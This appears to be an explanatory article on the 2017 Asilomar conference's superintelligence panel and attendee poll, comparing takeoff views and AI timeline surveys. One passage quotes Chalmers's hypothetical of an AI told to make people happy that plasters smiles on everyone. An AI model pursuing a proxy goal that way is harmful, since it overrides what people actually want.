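# The superintelligence panel and the attendee timeline poll at the 2017 Asilomar conference on beneficial AI

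## The conference and the questions it asked

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, brought about 150 people to the Asilomar conference grounds in California to discuss how to make artificial intelligence (AI) beneficial. People still cite a panel and a poll from that meeting. On the afternoon of 7 January, nine well-known guests discussed superintelligence, meaning AI with general intelligence far beyond the human level. The panel included Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. In the poll, attendees answered when they thought AI would reach the human level.

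The panel is easy to cite because of who sat on it and because anyone can watch it on YouTube. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who chaired it, also described it near the end of *Life 3.0* (2017), where he reported that all nine panelists thought superintelligence would probably come. The poll is easy to quote because it yields a year. People were still reading Tegmark's book in May 2026, when a book club discussed how the conference's principles were faring against the market pressures of the AI race. Johnson (2026) posted the session as *AI Book Club discussion recording of 'Life 3.0'*.

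Both the panellists and the attendees came by invitation, to a meeting with a purpose, and that purpose went back about three years.

### From Puerto Rico to Asilomar

Tegmark founded FLI in the spring of 2014 with his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn agreed to fund it with up to $100,000 a year. About thirty students, professors and other thinkers came to its first meeting, at the Tegmarks' house that March. They agreed that biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change deserved attention, but that the first big goal should be to bring AI safety research (work on making AI systems do what people want, without dangerous failures) into the mainstream.

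Concern about AI risk was not mainstream then. By Tegmark's account, AI researchers often dismissed talk of risk as Luddite scaremongering, and many who did worry kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist. He wrote an opinion piece on the subject with Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek. *The New York Times* and many other American newspapers turned it down, and it appeared on his Huffington Post blog instead.

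FLI responded with a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015, which the organisers tried to make respectable. They chose a beach resort, charged attendees nothing (Tallinn paid) and picked the least alarming title they could think of, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". They also recruited a scientific committee that leading researchers would recognise. Its members, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), included Russell, Peter Norvig of Google and three founders of DeepMind. Tegmark wanted to move the conversation "from worrying to working", because people who disagreed about how frightened to be might still agree on research that could start right away.

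FLI also barred journalists from Puerto Rico and imposed the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal afterwards who said what. The reason was the coverage of a talk Musk gave at MIT in the autumn of 2014. He spent an hour talking about space exploration, and at the very end a student asked him about AI. His answer included the phrase "we are summoning the demon", and most journalists reported nothing else. Tegmark concluded that journalists had an incentive to publicise divisions when he was trying to find common ground.

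The conference achieved its aims. Almost everyone there signed an open letter supporting safety research, and more than 8,000 people eventually signed it. Musk gave $10 million for a grants programme. About 300 teams applied for a total of about $100 million, and reviewers chose 37 of them.

The Asilomar panel also grew out of the Puerto Rico programme. On the Sunday morning FLI scheduled a session called "Creating human-level AI: how and when?", and the organisers asked speakers to leave the question of what would happen after that for the afternoon. The afternoon session was called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" and its speakers were Musk, Tallinn, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman. All four took part in the corresponding session at Asilomar two years later.

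### The programme

Asilomar began with a workshop for the grant recipients on 4 and 5 January. So many of the slides contained equations that Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, joked that he knew FLI had succeeded in establishing a research field once the meetings got boring. The main conference opened with a reception on the evening of 5 January and ran until lunchtime on the 8th. According to the schedule in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), the sessions were mostly about economics on Friday, advanced AI on Saturday, and law, policy and ethics on Sunday.

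On Saturday morning the organisers asked whether human-level AI would happen, "and if so, when and how?" Hassabis, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Yann LeCun of Facebook gave talks. Hassabis and LeCun then joined a panel with Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Jürgen Schmidhuber of the Swiss AI Lab, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute, Anca Dragan of Berkeley, Guru Banavar of IBM and Tom Gruber of Apple. The session covered dates and obstacles, and most of the speakers ran or advised large research groups.

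The superintelligence session began at three in the afternoon. Shane Legg of DeepMind, Bostrom and Tallinn spoke first. Then came the panel of nine:

- Elon Musk, of Tesla and SpaceX
- Demis Hassabis
- Stuart Russell
- Nick Bostrom, author of the 2014 book *Superintelligence*
- Ray Kurzweil, by then at Google
- David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University
- Bart Selman
- Jaan Tallinn
- Sam Harris, a writer

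A more technical panel on research priorities closed the afternoon, with Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, among its members.

Only Hassabis sat on both the morning panel and the panel of nine, though Kurzweil had given a morning talk. LeCun, Etzioni, Bengio and Schmidhuber did not join the discussion of superintelligence. FLI's topic for the nine also assumed success in building AGI (artificial general intelligence, another name for human-level AI): "If we succeed in building human-level AGI, then what are likely outcomes?" Tegmark did ask them on stage whether superintelligence was possible at all, but the session was planned as a discussion among people willing to accept FLI's assumption. Morning speakers were more likely to dispute it.

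Tegmark's examples of sceptics are the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, who compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng came to Asilomar, but FLI put him on Friday's panel about automation and work. Conn's lists of attendees do not include Brooks.

### Guests, sponsors and the reporting rule

The Future of Life Institute chose the guests, and its *Asilomar AI Principles* describes its conferences as "invite-only". The guests included the technical researchers Ilya Sutskever and Ian Goodfellow, but also the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the economist Jeffrey Sachs, Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Many of the AI researchers had publicly expressed doubts about superintelligence, as the blogger Scott Alexander, himself a guest, noted in Slate Star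 Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017). Because the guests were so varied, a poll of "attendees" could mean a poll of people who train neural networks or of everyone in the room, including lawyers and actors.

Bill Hibbard, who writes on the safety and ethics of AI, attended the Puerto Rico conference but was not invited to Asilomar. Ben Goertzel, who chairs a conference series on general AI, and the robot maker David Hanson were not invited either. Hibbard wrote in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that any of the three could have argued for a stronger principle on transparency if they had been there.

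The sponsors were the investor Alexander Tamas, the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines, the Open Philanthropy Project, Musk and Tallinn. Musk and Tallinn were also among the nine panellists, and Tallinn had co-founded FLI, which ran the event. Russell and Selman sat on the scientific organising committee. Russell, Selman and Bostrom had all spoken at the workshop as winners of grants from the FLI programme that Musk's money had started. Hassabis had served on the committee for the Puerto Rico conference. Kurzweil, Chalmers and Harris are not listed as funding or organising either conference, or as giving a grant talk at the workshop.

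None of this is a reason to doubt that the panelists believed what they said on stage. Musk, for example, had tweeted in August 2014, before Tegmark first contacted him, that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. But FLI drew most of its panel from people who already thought the subject worth time and money, which matters to anyone treating the nine panelists as a sample of expert opinion.

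The reporting rule at Asilomar was softer than the one in Puerto Rico. The organisers called it the "FrieNDA", a pun on NDA, or non-disclosure agreement, and under it FLI posted videos and slides only with the speaker's approval. Most speakers agreed. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) was already advertising the panel video on 2 February. The conference also discouraged guests from publishing detailed accounts of who said what, so that they would not have to worry about how others might report them. As a result, anyone can check a quotation from the nine panellists against the recording, but other guests' remarks over lunch or in the breakout groups survive mostly as general impressions.

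### The Asilomar AI Principles

The conference's official product was a list of 23 principles, which CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre that Tallinn co-founded, called a major outcome. FLI's staff distilled a draft from existing reports, revised it with the guests and kept only the principles that at least 90% of them supported. Under the Common Good principle, people should develop superintelligence only if it serves ethical ideals that are widely shared and benefits everyone. Under Capability Caution, where there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Tegmark points out that anyone who declares superintelligence impossible violates this principle. A sceptic could still sign it, since it doesn't require believing that superintelligence is possible. In the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar*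 (2017), Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the wording but worried that it hinted at an immediate danger.

### Four questions

Tegmark defines human-level AI, or AGI, as the "ability to accomplish any cognitive task at least as well as humans" and superintelligence as "general intelligence far beyond human level". He does not claim that his definitions are better than anyone else's, and other surveys use different ones.

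His bar for human-level AI is high because of the word "any". A system that beat every human at mathematics and programming but could not learn some ordinary office task would not qualify. The definition does not specify whether "humans" means typical people or the best expert in each field, and nobody has quantified "far beyond". Machines in 2017 already beat the best humans at chess and Go, so a machine that caught up on everything else would already be superhuman at some things. Two people could therefore watch the same machine improve and disagree about when it went from human-level AI to superintelligence.

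With these definitions, we can separate four questions that people often conflate. FLI's own phrasing did not always separate them. In *Let's Get Prepared!*, an essay written two years before Asilomar, Tegmark (2015) listed among the questions that the institute was exploring "When, if ever, will machines outcompete humans at all intellectual tasks?", which combines the question of whether this will happen with the question of when.

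| Question | What an answer looks like | Where it came up at Asilomar |
|---|---|---|
| Is superintelligence possible? | Yes or no | The panel of nine |
| Will it happen? | A probability | The panel of nine |
| When will human-level AI arrive? | A year, the arrival date | Saturday's morning session and the attendee poll |
| How long from human-level AI to superintelligence? | A length of time, the takeoff time | The panel of nine, and a workshop panel on "fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff" |

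Answering one of these questions settles little about the others. Tegmark, for example, argues from physics that superintelligence is possible, because a brain consists of quarks and electrons arranged so as to compute, and no known law prevents a more intelligent arrangement. Someone can accept this argument and still doubt that people will ever build superintelligence, because it may be too hard, or a catastrophe or a ban may come first. Tegmark mentions fusion power plants and flying cars as technologies that people promised too early, and physics forbids neither.

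The best-known sceptics of the time mostly argued about dates. Brooks told Tegmark in December 2014 that he was 100% sure human-level AI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime. This was a claim about timing, and it does not commit Brooks to thinking superintelligence impossible. Tegmark writes that Ng did care about safety but expected a longer wait, and so gave priority to nearer problems. Pollsters usually ask about dates too, specifically how many years it will be until human-level AI has at least a 50% chance of existing. Naming a year in response is a much weaker claim than predicting that human-level AI will arrive then. In such a poll, the AI researchers at Puerto Rico gave a median answer of 2055, with some guessing hundreds of years or more.

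Takeoff time is the easiest of the four to misread, because it is also measured in years. Suppose one person expects human-level AI in 2040 and superintelligence fifty years later, while a second expects human-level AI in 2090 and superintelligence the next day. Both expect superintelligence in about 2090, but their answers to the attendee poll would be fifty years apart, and on the panel one would describe a gradual change and the other a sudden one. They would also want quite different preparations, because only the first expects to have decades of living with human-level machines in which to learn from mistakes.

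Mixing up the two spans makes the panel sound much more urgent than it was. The Trustless Computing Association, in *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*, reported that everyone on the panel thought superintelligence "may be just years or a decade away". But Tegmark had asked the nine panelists how long superintelligence would take counting from the arrival of human-level AI, whenever that might be, not from January 2017.

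## What the nine panellists said

Tegmark opened the panel by asking the nine guests quick questions, which they could answer with "yes", "no" or "it's complicated". This took about three minutes of a session that ran for more than fifty. Pepping (2017), in *AI SUPERINTELLIGENCE*, wrote that the panel then discussed the timescale, how to slow it down, risks and ways to reduce them, and the upsides.

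All nine said that superintelligence is possible. Tegmark then asked whether it will actually happen. According to Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think*, most of them said yes without hesitation, Bostrom said "probably" and Musk was clearly joking. Harris added that a catastrophe or other world-changing event might prevent it. The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease* (2017) reported that all nine said yes and that Musk pretended to disagree, to the audience's delight. The two accounts therefore conflict over Bostrom's answer. Musk made his actual opinion clear later in the session, when he said that either we are heading for superintelligence or civilisation ends.

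FLI had also listed the question "What would we like to happen?", but neither account mentions a quick round on whether the nine wanted superintelligence. Some of them indicated their preferences later. Bostrom wanted it to come slowly. Musk thought the only alternative was ruin, so he saw the only remaining choice as what kind of world to have with it.

### Days or years

The panel disagreed about how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Marketing AI Institute reported that several panellists expected it to take years and others expected days, but did not name them. 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017) described a consensus on years, "apart from Musk who plays to the crowd". Musk is the only panellist whom either account identifies as expecting days, so it is unclear whether anyone else did.

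Musk may have been performing, but he stated the view explicitly. He said that once AI is as smart as "the smartest most inventive human", it might take "only a matter of days" to outdo all of humanity combined. He was counting from a late point, since a machine might match an average person at everything years before it matched the most inventive one. Someone counting from the average person could answer "years" and still agree with Musk about everything that will happen.

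Selman doubted that there would be a single moment to count from. He expected AI to pass humans in a number of areas, "but not in all at the same time". If machines overtook the best humans at mathematics in one year, at law five years later and at managing people ten years after that, human-level AI by Tegmark's definition would arrive only with the last of these. Machines would by then have been superhuman at mathematics for fifteen years. Very little might remain to be done before superintelligence, so "days" could be the right answer even though the overall change had been gradual.

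Kurzweil thought people wouldn't recognise AGI when it first arrived. Whenever AI masters something, such as chess or Go, they decide that it wasn't really AI, and he expected the same argument over AGI. By the time the argument ended, he said, we would realise that AGI had "been around for a few years". This only makes sense if takeoff is slow, because if superintelligence followed AGI within days, people wouldn't have years to argue about whether AGI had arrived.

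In January 2026, Hassabis discussed what follows AGI at the World Economic Forum in Davos with Dario Amodei, by then head of the AI company Anthropic, who had sat on the technical panel at Asilomar on the same afternoon as the nine. Hassabis said that "we would be in uncharted territory", according to the World Economic Forum transcript, and Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* reported that both men agreed on this. They differed over speed. Amodei stressed a loop in which AI helps to write the code and do the research for its successors. Hassabis was more cautious, and thought coding and mathematics somewhat easier to automate than the natural sciences, partly because people can check the output. Biologists, chemists and physicists have to wait months or years for experiments, and more computing power alone won't shorten the wait.

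If Hassabis is right, takeoff could be fast in mathematics and slow in biology, which is close to what Selman had said. Neither he nor Amodei could cite a measured takeoff time, because both were discussing AGI as something in the future.

### Slowing it down, and what to hope for

A fast takeoff would leave little time to correct mistakes, and the panel went on to discuss whether anyone could slow it down. According to the Trustless Computing Association's rough transcription, Bostrom said "it would be great if it went slow" but found it hard to see how it could. He said that whoever gets to superintelligence first gains a huge advantage, and that the forces pushing AI forward are too big for anyone to change the overall speed much. He saw more hope in changing the size of the leader's lead, because a project that is comfortably ahead can stop for a few months at the critical time without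 losing its lead, while one that is a week ahead can't. He wondered whether this was a reason to want a society in which AI is restricted and unified.

Hassabis wanted the most capable developers to reach an agreement, perhaps on safety procedures or on verifying their systems even if it took three years. He worried that developers in a race would cut corners on safety, because safety work adds nothing to what an AI can do and may even limit it. He expected coordination to be hard when national governments were involved. He also said people had not thought enough about how many of these AIs there should be, or who should set their goals.

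Bostrom's plan works only if one project is far ahead, while Hassabis's needs several projects to stop together, each with some way of knowing that the others had stopped. Under either plan, if takeoff lasts days, developers would have to pause before they reached human level, when they would have the least evidence that a pause was needed.

Harris acknowledged that he came from outside the field. In a passage that Big Think quoted, he said that people find it consoling to hear that superintelligence is 50 or 100 years away, but that they are assuming they know how long it will take to build it safely. If safety takes 80 years of work and superintelligence arrives in 60, people who relax for the first 30 have made things much worse.

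Harris's argument applies to any arrival date, so no poll about dates could refute it. But it doesn't show that safety work will take a long time. A sceptic can also reply that the work will go faster once people know what kind of machines they are dealing with, and that people could work on other problems in the intervening decades.

Kurzweil also thought a slow takeoff might be better, but he didn't think engineers alone could make it go well. They might build the safest AI possible, he said, and still end up with a totalitarian political system. He was less convincing when he said that "Human AI is by definition at human levels, therefore is human" and concluded that making AI ethical is the same problem as making people ethical, because a machine could match people at every task without wanting what they want. Chalmers gave an example in a debate that John Brockman published as *Is Superintelligence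 Impossible?* (2019). If designers built an AI to make people happy and tested for happiness by looking for smiles, he said, it might plaster smiles on everyone.

Musk was the most specific about what a good future would look like. He said we are already cyborgs because phones and computers extend what we can do, but we are very slow at getting information out of our heads. He wanted a fast connection between computers and the cortex to replace the "meat sticks" (fingers) we now use. He also wanted AI to be available to anyone, because a small group with sole access to it could become dictators. He quoted the historian Lord Acton on freedom as the distribution of power and despotism as its concentration.

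This is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's suggestion. A single project with a long lead might be able to stop and think, but it would also have the concentrated power that Musk feared. Musk's plan also fits badly with his own answer on takeoff. If the first such machine outthinks all of humanity within days, there would hardly be time to give everyone else one, and a faster connection to the cortex wouldn't help much. Erik Brynjolfsson, an MIT economist in the audience, then asked whether AI tends towards winner-take-all outcomes, in which whoever is ahead pulls further ahead, and what could be done to share the prosperity widely.

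Press accounts of the session focused on Musk, and the ones cited here quote only the quick answers from Russell, Tallinn and Chalmers. Seven years earlier, however, Chalmers had published his reasons for taking superintelligence seriously.

### Why superintelligence seems possible

The simplest argument for the unanimous answer comes from Tegmark, who argues from physics that the brain is matter that computes and that no known law makes it the best possible arrangement of matter for computing.

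Someone who thinks the mind depends on something non-physical can reject the argument at the start, though most scientists wouldn't. A better objection is to the claim about limits, because knowing of no law against something is weak evidence that it can exist. But there is also positive evidence that brains fall well short of the limit. Evolution had to fit the brain inside a skull, build it from materials that cells can make and run it on about 20 watts. Nerve signals travel at about 120 metres per second at best, and signals in a computer travel more than a million times faster. A human-like mind running a million times faster would get through a century of thinking in under an hour. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution, working under those constraints, had produced the most intelligent thing that physics allows.

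According to Marketing AI Institute, one of the panel's assumptions was that there is no physical limit to processing power. This is almost certainly false, since energy and the speed of light limit any computer, but the argument only requires the limit to be well above the brain's processing power.

All this establishes only that such a machine could exist. Chalmers argued for a prediction in his 2010 paper "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis". He wrote AI for human-level AI, AI+ for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for superintelligence, which he took to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

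1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" meant within centuries and "soon after" meant within decades, so Chalmers committed himself to much less than Musk did on stage. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest. Harris's proviso was a defeater.

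Chalmers had two main reasons for expecting human-level AI. If the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to emulate it on a computer. And evolution, a process without understanding, produced human intelligence, so engineers with some understanding should be able to produce it too.

To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers relied on an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't make the children more intelligent. He conceded that brain emulation has the same problem, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. But if people create AI by writing or training programs, better programs or more training should take it past the human level.

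Takeoff concerns the step from AI+ to AI++. It rests on an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965, that a machine better than humans at designing machines can design one better than itself, which can design a better one again. For this to go far, gains in intelligence have to keep producing comparable gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, 25 generations multiply capability nearly elevenfold. But if each gain is only half as large as the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), capability never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. Both cases begin with the same 10% improvement, so a successful first round of self-improvement wouldn't show which one applies.

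### Dennett's bridge across the Atlantic

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University, debated Chalmers in Brooklyn on 9 March 2019, in front of more than 1,200 people. He didn't dispute that the machines in question are possible, but he compared many imagined AI projects to a bridge across the Atlantic. Such a bridge is possible, he said, but nobody will build it in a thousand years, because it would cost too much and be foolish.

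He applied this most firmly to conscious AI, saying "we're not going to see it". He thought we already have plenty of conscious agents, and that the ones we made would not be as good. He wanted "smart tools" and not artificial colleagues, because a colleague is someone who can take moral responsibility for a decision. He also estimated that Watson, IBM's question-answering system, was less than 1% of an intelligent, conscious AI, and that turning it into an autonomous agent would take many person-centuries of work that nobody yet knew how to do. He worried more that people would come to depend on machines that were merely clever, as drivers who use GPS forget how to read a map.

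Chalmers agreed that superintelligence was far off. He expected no general human-level AI within twenty years, though perhaps within the century, and no superintelligence within fifty years. But he thought an AI that equalled humans at designing AI would surpass them at it within a year or two. He also doubted that people would stop at AI tools. He said Tesla's cars used to show the driver a route, and then the company added a button that let the car follow the route by itself. He expected armies and financial firms to automate decisions too, and for stronger reasons, because waiting for a human to approve each one is slow. He doubted that the Asilomar principle against an arms race would have much effect once the Americans and the Chinese were competing. When he asked an audience at the West Point military academy whether superintelligence should be prevented, they said no, and added that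 an American one was better than a Chinese one.

AI differs from the bridge, which is expensive and useless until it is finished. Companies can sell each improvement in AI along the way, and they can keep building slightly better systems without anyone deciding to build superintelligence. Dennett's case is also weaker against machines that are not conscious. Russell had sent in a question asking whether there could be a middle ground between tools and conscious entities, consisting of programs that pursue goals in the real world with any level of competence but without being conscious. Dennett replied that we can have very intelligent systems that are not conscious in any interesting way. Tegmark defines superintelligence by what it can do, so a system of that kind could qualify.

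Dennett's argument does bear on Tegmark's question of whether superintelligence will happen. He hoped people would see that autonomous machines are a bad idea and not build them, which in Chalmers's terms would be a defeater. He didn't say they were sure to see it. He told Chalmers that if market pressure does make such machines inevitable, "then we're in for a very bad future indeed".

### Weighing the answers

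All nine panellists said superintelligence is possible, but their agreement adds little to the argument for that, which anyone can check for themselves. Their answers on whether it will happen matter more, because that question calls for judgements about technology, money and politics, which can't be derived from physics. None of the quick answers came with a probability, though. One person might say "yes" at 75% and another "probably" at 90%, so Bostrom may not have been the most doubtful panellist.

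The panellists also answered aloud, in turn, in front of their peers. Each speaker after the first had heard at least one colleague's answer, and the last would have had to contradict as many as eight well-known people to say "no". Collecting written answers before anyone spoke would have avoided this. The panellists disagreed about takeoff a few minutes later under the same conditions, which is some evidence that they weren't just conforming, unless 33rd Square was right that the only dissenter was Musk, playing to the crowd.

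## The attendee poll on when human-level AI would arrive

Tegmark gives the result of the attendee poll in a single sentence of *Life 3.0*, towards the end of his chapter on the intelligence explosion. He writes that about half of the AI experts at Puerto Rico in 2015 had guessed that human-level AI would arrive by 2055, and that at a follow-up conference two years later "this had dropped to 2047". He doesn't name the follow-up conference in that passage, but elsewhere he calls Asilomar the sequel to Puerto Rico, and the dates fit. So the median (middle) answer at Asilomar was 2047, thirty years after the conference.

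Even the drop is open to doubt. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a web page that shares much of its text with the first chapter of the book, has almost the same sentence about the 2015 poll but gives the median as 2045. If that is right, the median moved two years later between the conferences. The book is probably the better source, since Tegmark gives 2055 in two separate chapters and the word "dropped" only makes sense with the later year. The institute's *AI faq* reports that most of the AI researchers at Puerto Rico put the odds of human-level AI this century above 50% and that many expected it much sooner, which fits either year.

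### What FLI left out

Tegmark doesn't give the exact wording of the question, how many people answered, the response rate or the spread of the answers, and FLI doesn't seem to have published these details elsewhere. This may be why neither poll appears in *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a catalogue of 20 surveys that the research group AI Impacts was still updating in January 2024. The catalogue includes very informal work, such as the answers of about ten AI experts whom the economist Robin Hanson happened to ask.

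Tegmark describes the Puerto Rico question in two ways, which can produce different answers. In one chapter, the researchers say how many years it will be until human-level AI has at least a 50% chance of existing, and in another they guess when it will happen. Someone might think there is a 40% chance that people never build human-level AI, but that if they do, the 2040s are the most likely decade. Her best guess might be 2045, while the year by which she gives it a 50% chance of existing might be 2080.

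It is also unclear whose answers were counted. Tegmark refers to "AI researchers" at Puerto Rico in one place and "AI experts" in another, and he doesn't say who answered at Asilomar. He also doesn't say when during the conference people answered. Saturday morning's talks were about when human-level AI would arrive, so a poll on Friday could have had different results from one on Saturday afternoon. If only twenty of the roughly 150 guests replied, two or three different answers could have shifted the median by years.

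### How a median can move

Without the spread of answers, readers can't tell whether the attendees roughly agreed on the 2040s or were deeply divided. If seven people answered 2030, 2035, 2045, 2055, 2100, 2300 and "never", for example, the median would be the fourth answer, 2055. It would still be 2055 if the last three had said 2060, 2065 and 2070 instead, even though all seven would then expect human-level AI by 2070.

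If the person who said "never" skips the second conference and someone who expects human-level AI in 2040 comes instead, the answers become 2030, 2035, 2040, 2045, 2055, 2100 and 2300. The median falls from 2055 to 2045, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Real surveys have late answers like these. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when a single AI system could do 99% of the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median answer for a 50% chance was 50 years, but the mean was 106 because some people gave very distant dates. Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 gave at least one answer of more than 5,000 years. The researchers took these answers to mean "never", which can't be averaged with numbers of years.

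The guest list changed between FLI's two conferences. Tegmark's book has a group photograph from each, with captions listing 79 people at Puerto Rico and 146 at Asilomar. Only 45 names are in both. The captions are not complete guest lists, but with about a hundred new names at Asilomar, the median could easily have moved eight years without anyone changing their mind.

People may also have changed their minds between the two conferences, because in March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Many researchers had expected that to take another decade.

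Asking the same people twice would separate the two explanations. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, did this with some people who had answered a similar survey in 2016. Their combined forecast for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. The forecast from the full 2019 sample hardly differed from the 2016 survey's. FLI could have done the same with the people who attended both of its conferences.

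### Surveys from the same years

Four guests at Asilomar were working on better-documented surveys around that time: Katja Grace, Allan Dafoe, Owain Evans and Toby Walsh. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 (21%) replied in May and June 2016. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years, or by about 2061, and a 10% chance that this would happen within nine years.

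Grace and her colleagues tried to avoid hearing only from people with strong views. They left the survey's topic out of the invitation, and the questions took 12 minutes. They also compared the people who replied with a random sample of 399 who hadn't, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. FLI's guests, by contrast, had agreed to spend several days discussing how to make AI beneficial.

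The survey's results also depended heavily on wording. Some respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task. Their combined forecast was 122 years, even though the two questions should have similar answers, since a machine that can do every task can do every job. Answers also differed depending on whether the question asked for a date or a probability. AI Impacts reported that people who named the year with a 50% chance of human-level AI gave a median of 40 years, but when others estimated the chance within 40 years, their median was only 30%. A change of eight years between two polls with unpublished wording is small compared with these effects.

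Forecasts also varied with where researchers had been undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference. A conference could therefore change its median forecast a good deal by inviting people from other countries, even if they were no more or less distinguished.

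Walsh ran his survey from late January to early February 2017, only weeks after Asilomar. According to AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*, it had 849 participants, and the median years for a 50% chance of human-level AI were 2061 for AI experts, 2065 for robotics experts and 2039 for non-experts, who were readers of an article about AI on the website The Conversation. Walsh interpolated these medians from the answer options, which were 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never". He concluded in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that the public might need to lower its expectations about the speed of progress.

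The Asilomar median of 2047 falls between the medians for Walsh's experts and non-experts. If FLI counted everyone in the room, a mix of experts and non-experts could explain this. But if it counted only AI researchers, those researchers expected human-level AI 14 years sooner than the AI researchers Walsh surveyed a few weeks later.

A difference in definitions is unlikely to explain the gap. Walsh asked when a computer would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Tegmark's human-level AI has to be able to do any cognitive task, which is harder, so people should expect it later. If the Asilomar poll used Tegmark's definition, attendees gave an earlier date for something harder.

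Walsh took his definition from an older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). That survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013 with four groups, found a median date of around 2040–2050 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. More than 40% of its 170 respondents came from conferences on general AI, and this group gave the earliest dates. Walsh's experts, who had published at mainstream AI and robotics conferences, gave dates at least a decade later.

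| Survey | Who answered | Replies | What machines have to do | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Four groups, including people at general AI conferences | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | Around 2040–2050 |
| Puerto Rico, 2015 | AI researchers at the conference | Unpublished | Reach human level | 2055 (2045 on FLI's website) |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
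| Asilomar, January 2017 | Attendees | Unpublished | Reach human level | 2047 |
| Walsh, early 2017 | AI experts | 200 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2061 |
| Walsh, early 2017 | Robotics experts | 101 | Same | 2065 |
| Walsh, early 2017 | Non-experts | 548 | Same | 2039 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | People at three AI conferences | 164 | 99% of paid tasks, in one system | 2068 |

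The best evidence that the choice of conference matters comes from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who approached people at random at two mainstream events, ICML and IJCAI, and at a joint conference on human-level AI, and asked them all the same questions about future AI. Which conference people attended had a statistically significant effect on every forecast, even after the researchers controlled for job, region and gender. Those at the conference on human-level AI expected it sooner and were more certain about when.

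This is a selection effect, a distortion that occurs when the people you ask differ systematically from the group you take them to represent. AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect one among researchers who work on general AI. People who think a project will succeed soon are more likely to join it, and people tend to be too optimistic about their own projects. Conferences about the effects of AI also attract people who think those effects are worth discussing now. Coefficient Giving, which had helped pay for Asilomar under its earlier name, the Open Philanthropy Project, complained in a review of timelines that many surveys had no objective criterion for choosing people. One of its examples was a survey of people who had attended a particular conference.

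So the Asilomar median was probably earlier than a poll of AI researchers in general would have produced, but not necessarily less accurate. As AI Impacts also points out, the people who work most directly on human-level AI know the most about it. In January 2017, Hassabis, Legg and Sutskever knew more about what the leading companies were about to try than most people who had published a paper at a machine-learning conference. FLI had also invited some people who doubted that superintelligence was coming, which would have made the median later.

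### Where forecasts stand in 2026

A much larger survey also produced the year 2047. In 2023, Grace and other researchers surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, and a journal published the results in 2025. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. AI Impacts based that figure on the 1,714 people who answered this question. The forecast is separate from Tegmark's 2047, though the two are easy to confuse. It came from different people, who answered when 2047 was 24 years away instead of 30.

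The forecast was 13 years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey, after barely changing between 2016 and 2022. The forecast for full automation of all occupations also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116. But the two forecasts still differed by 69 years, so the odd effect of wording seen in 2016 persisted.

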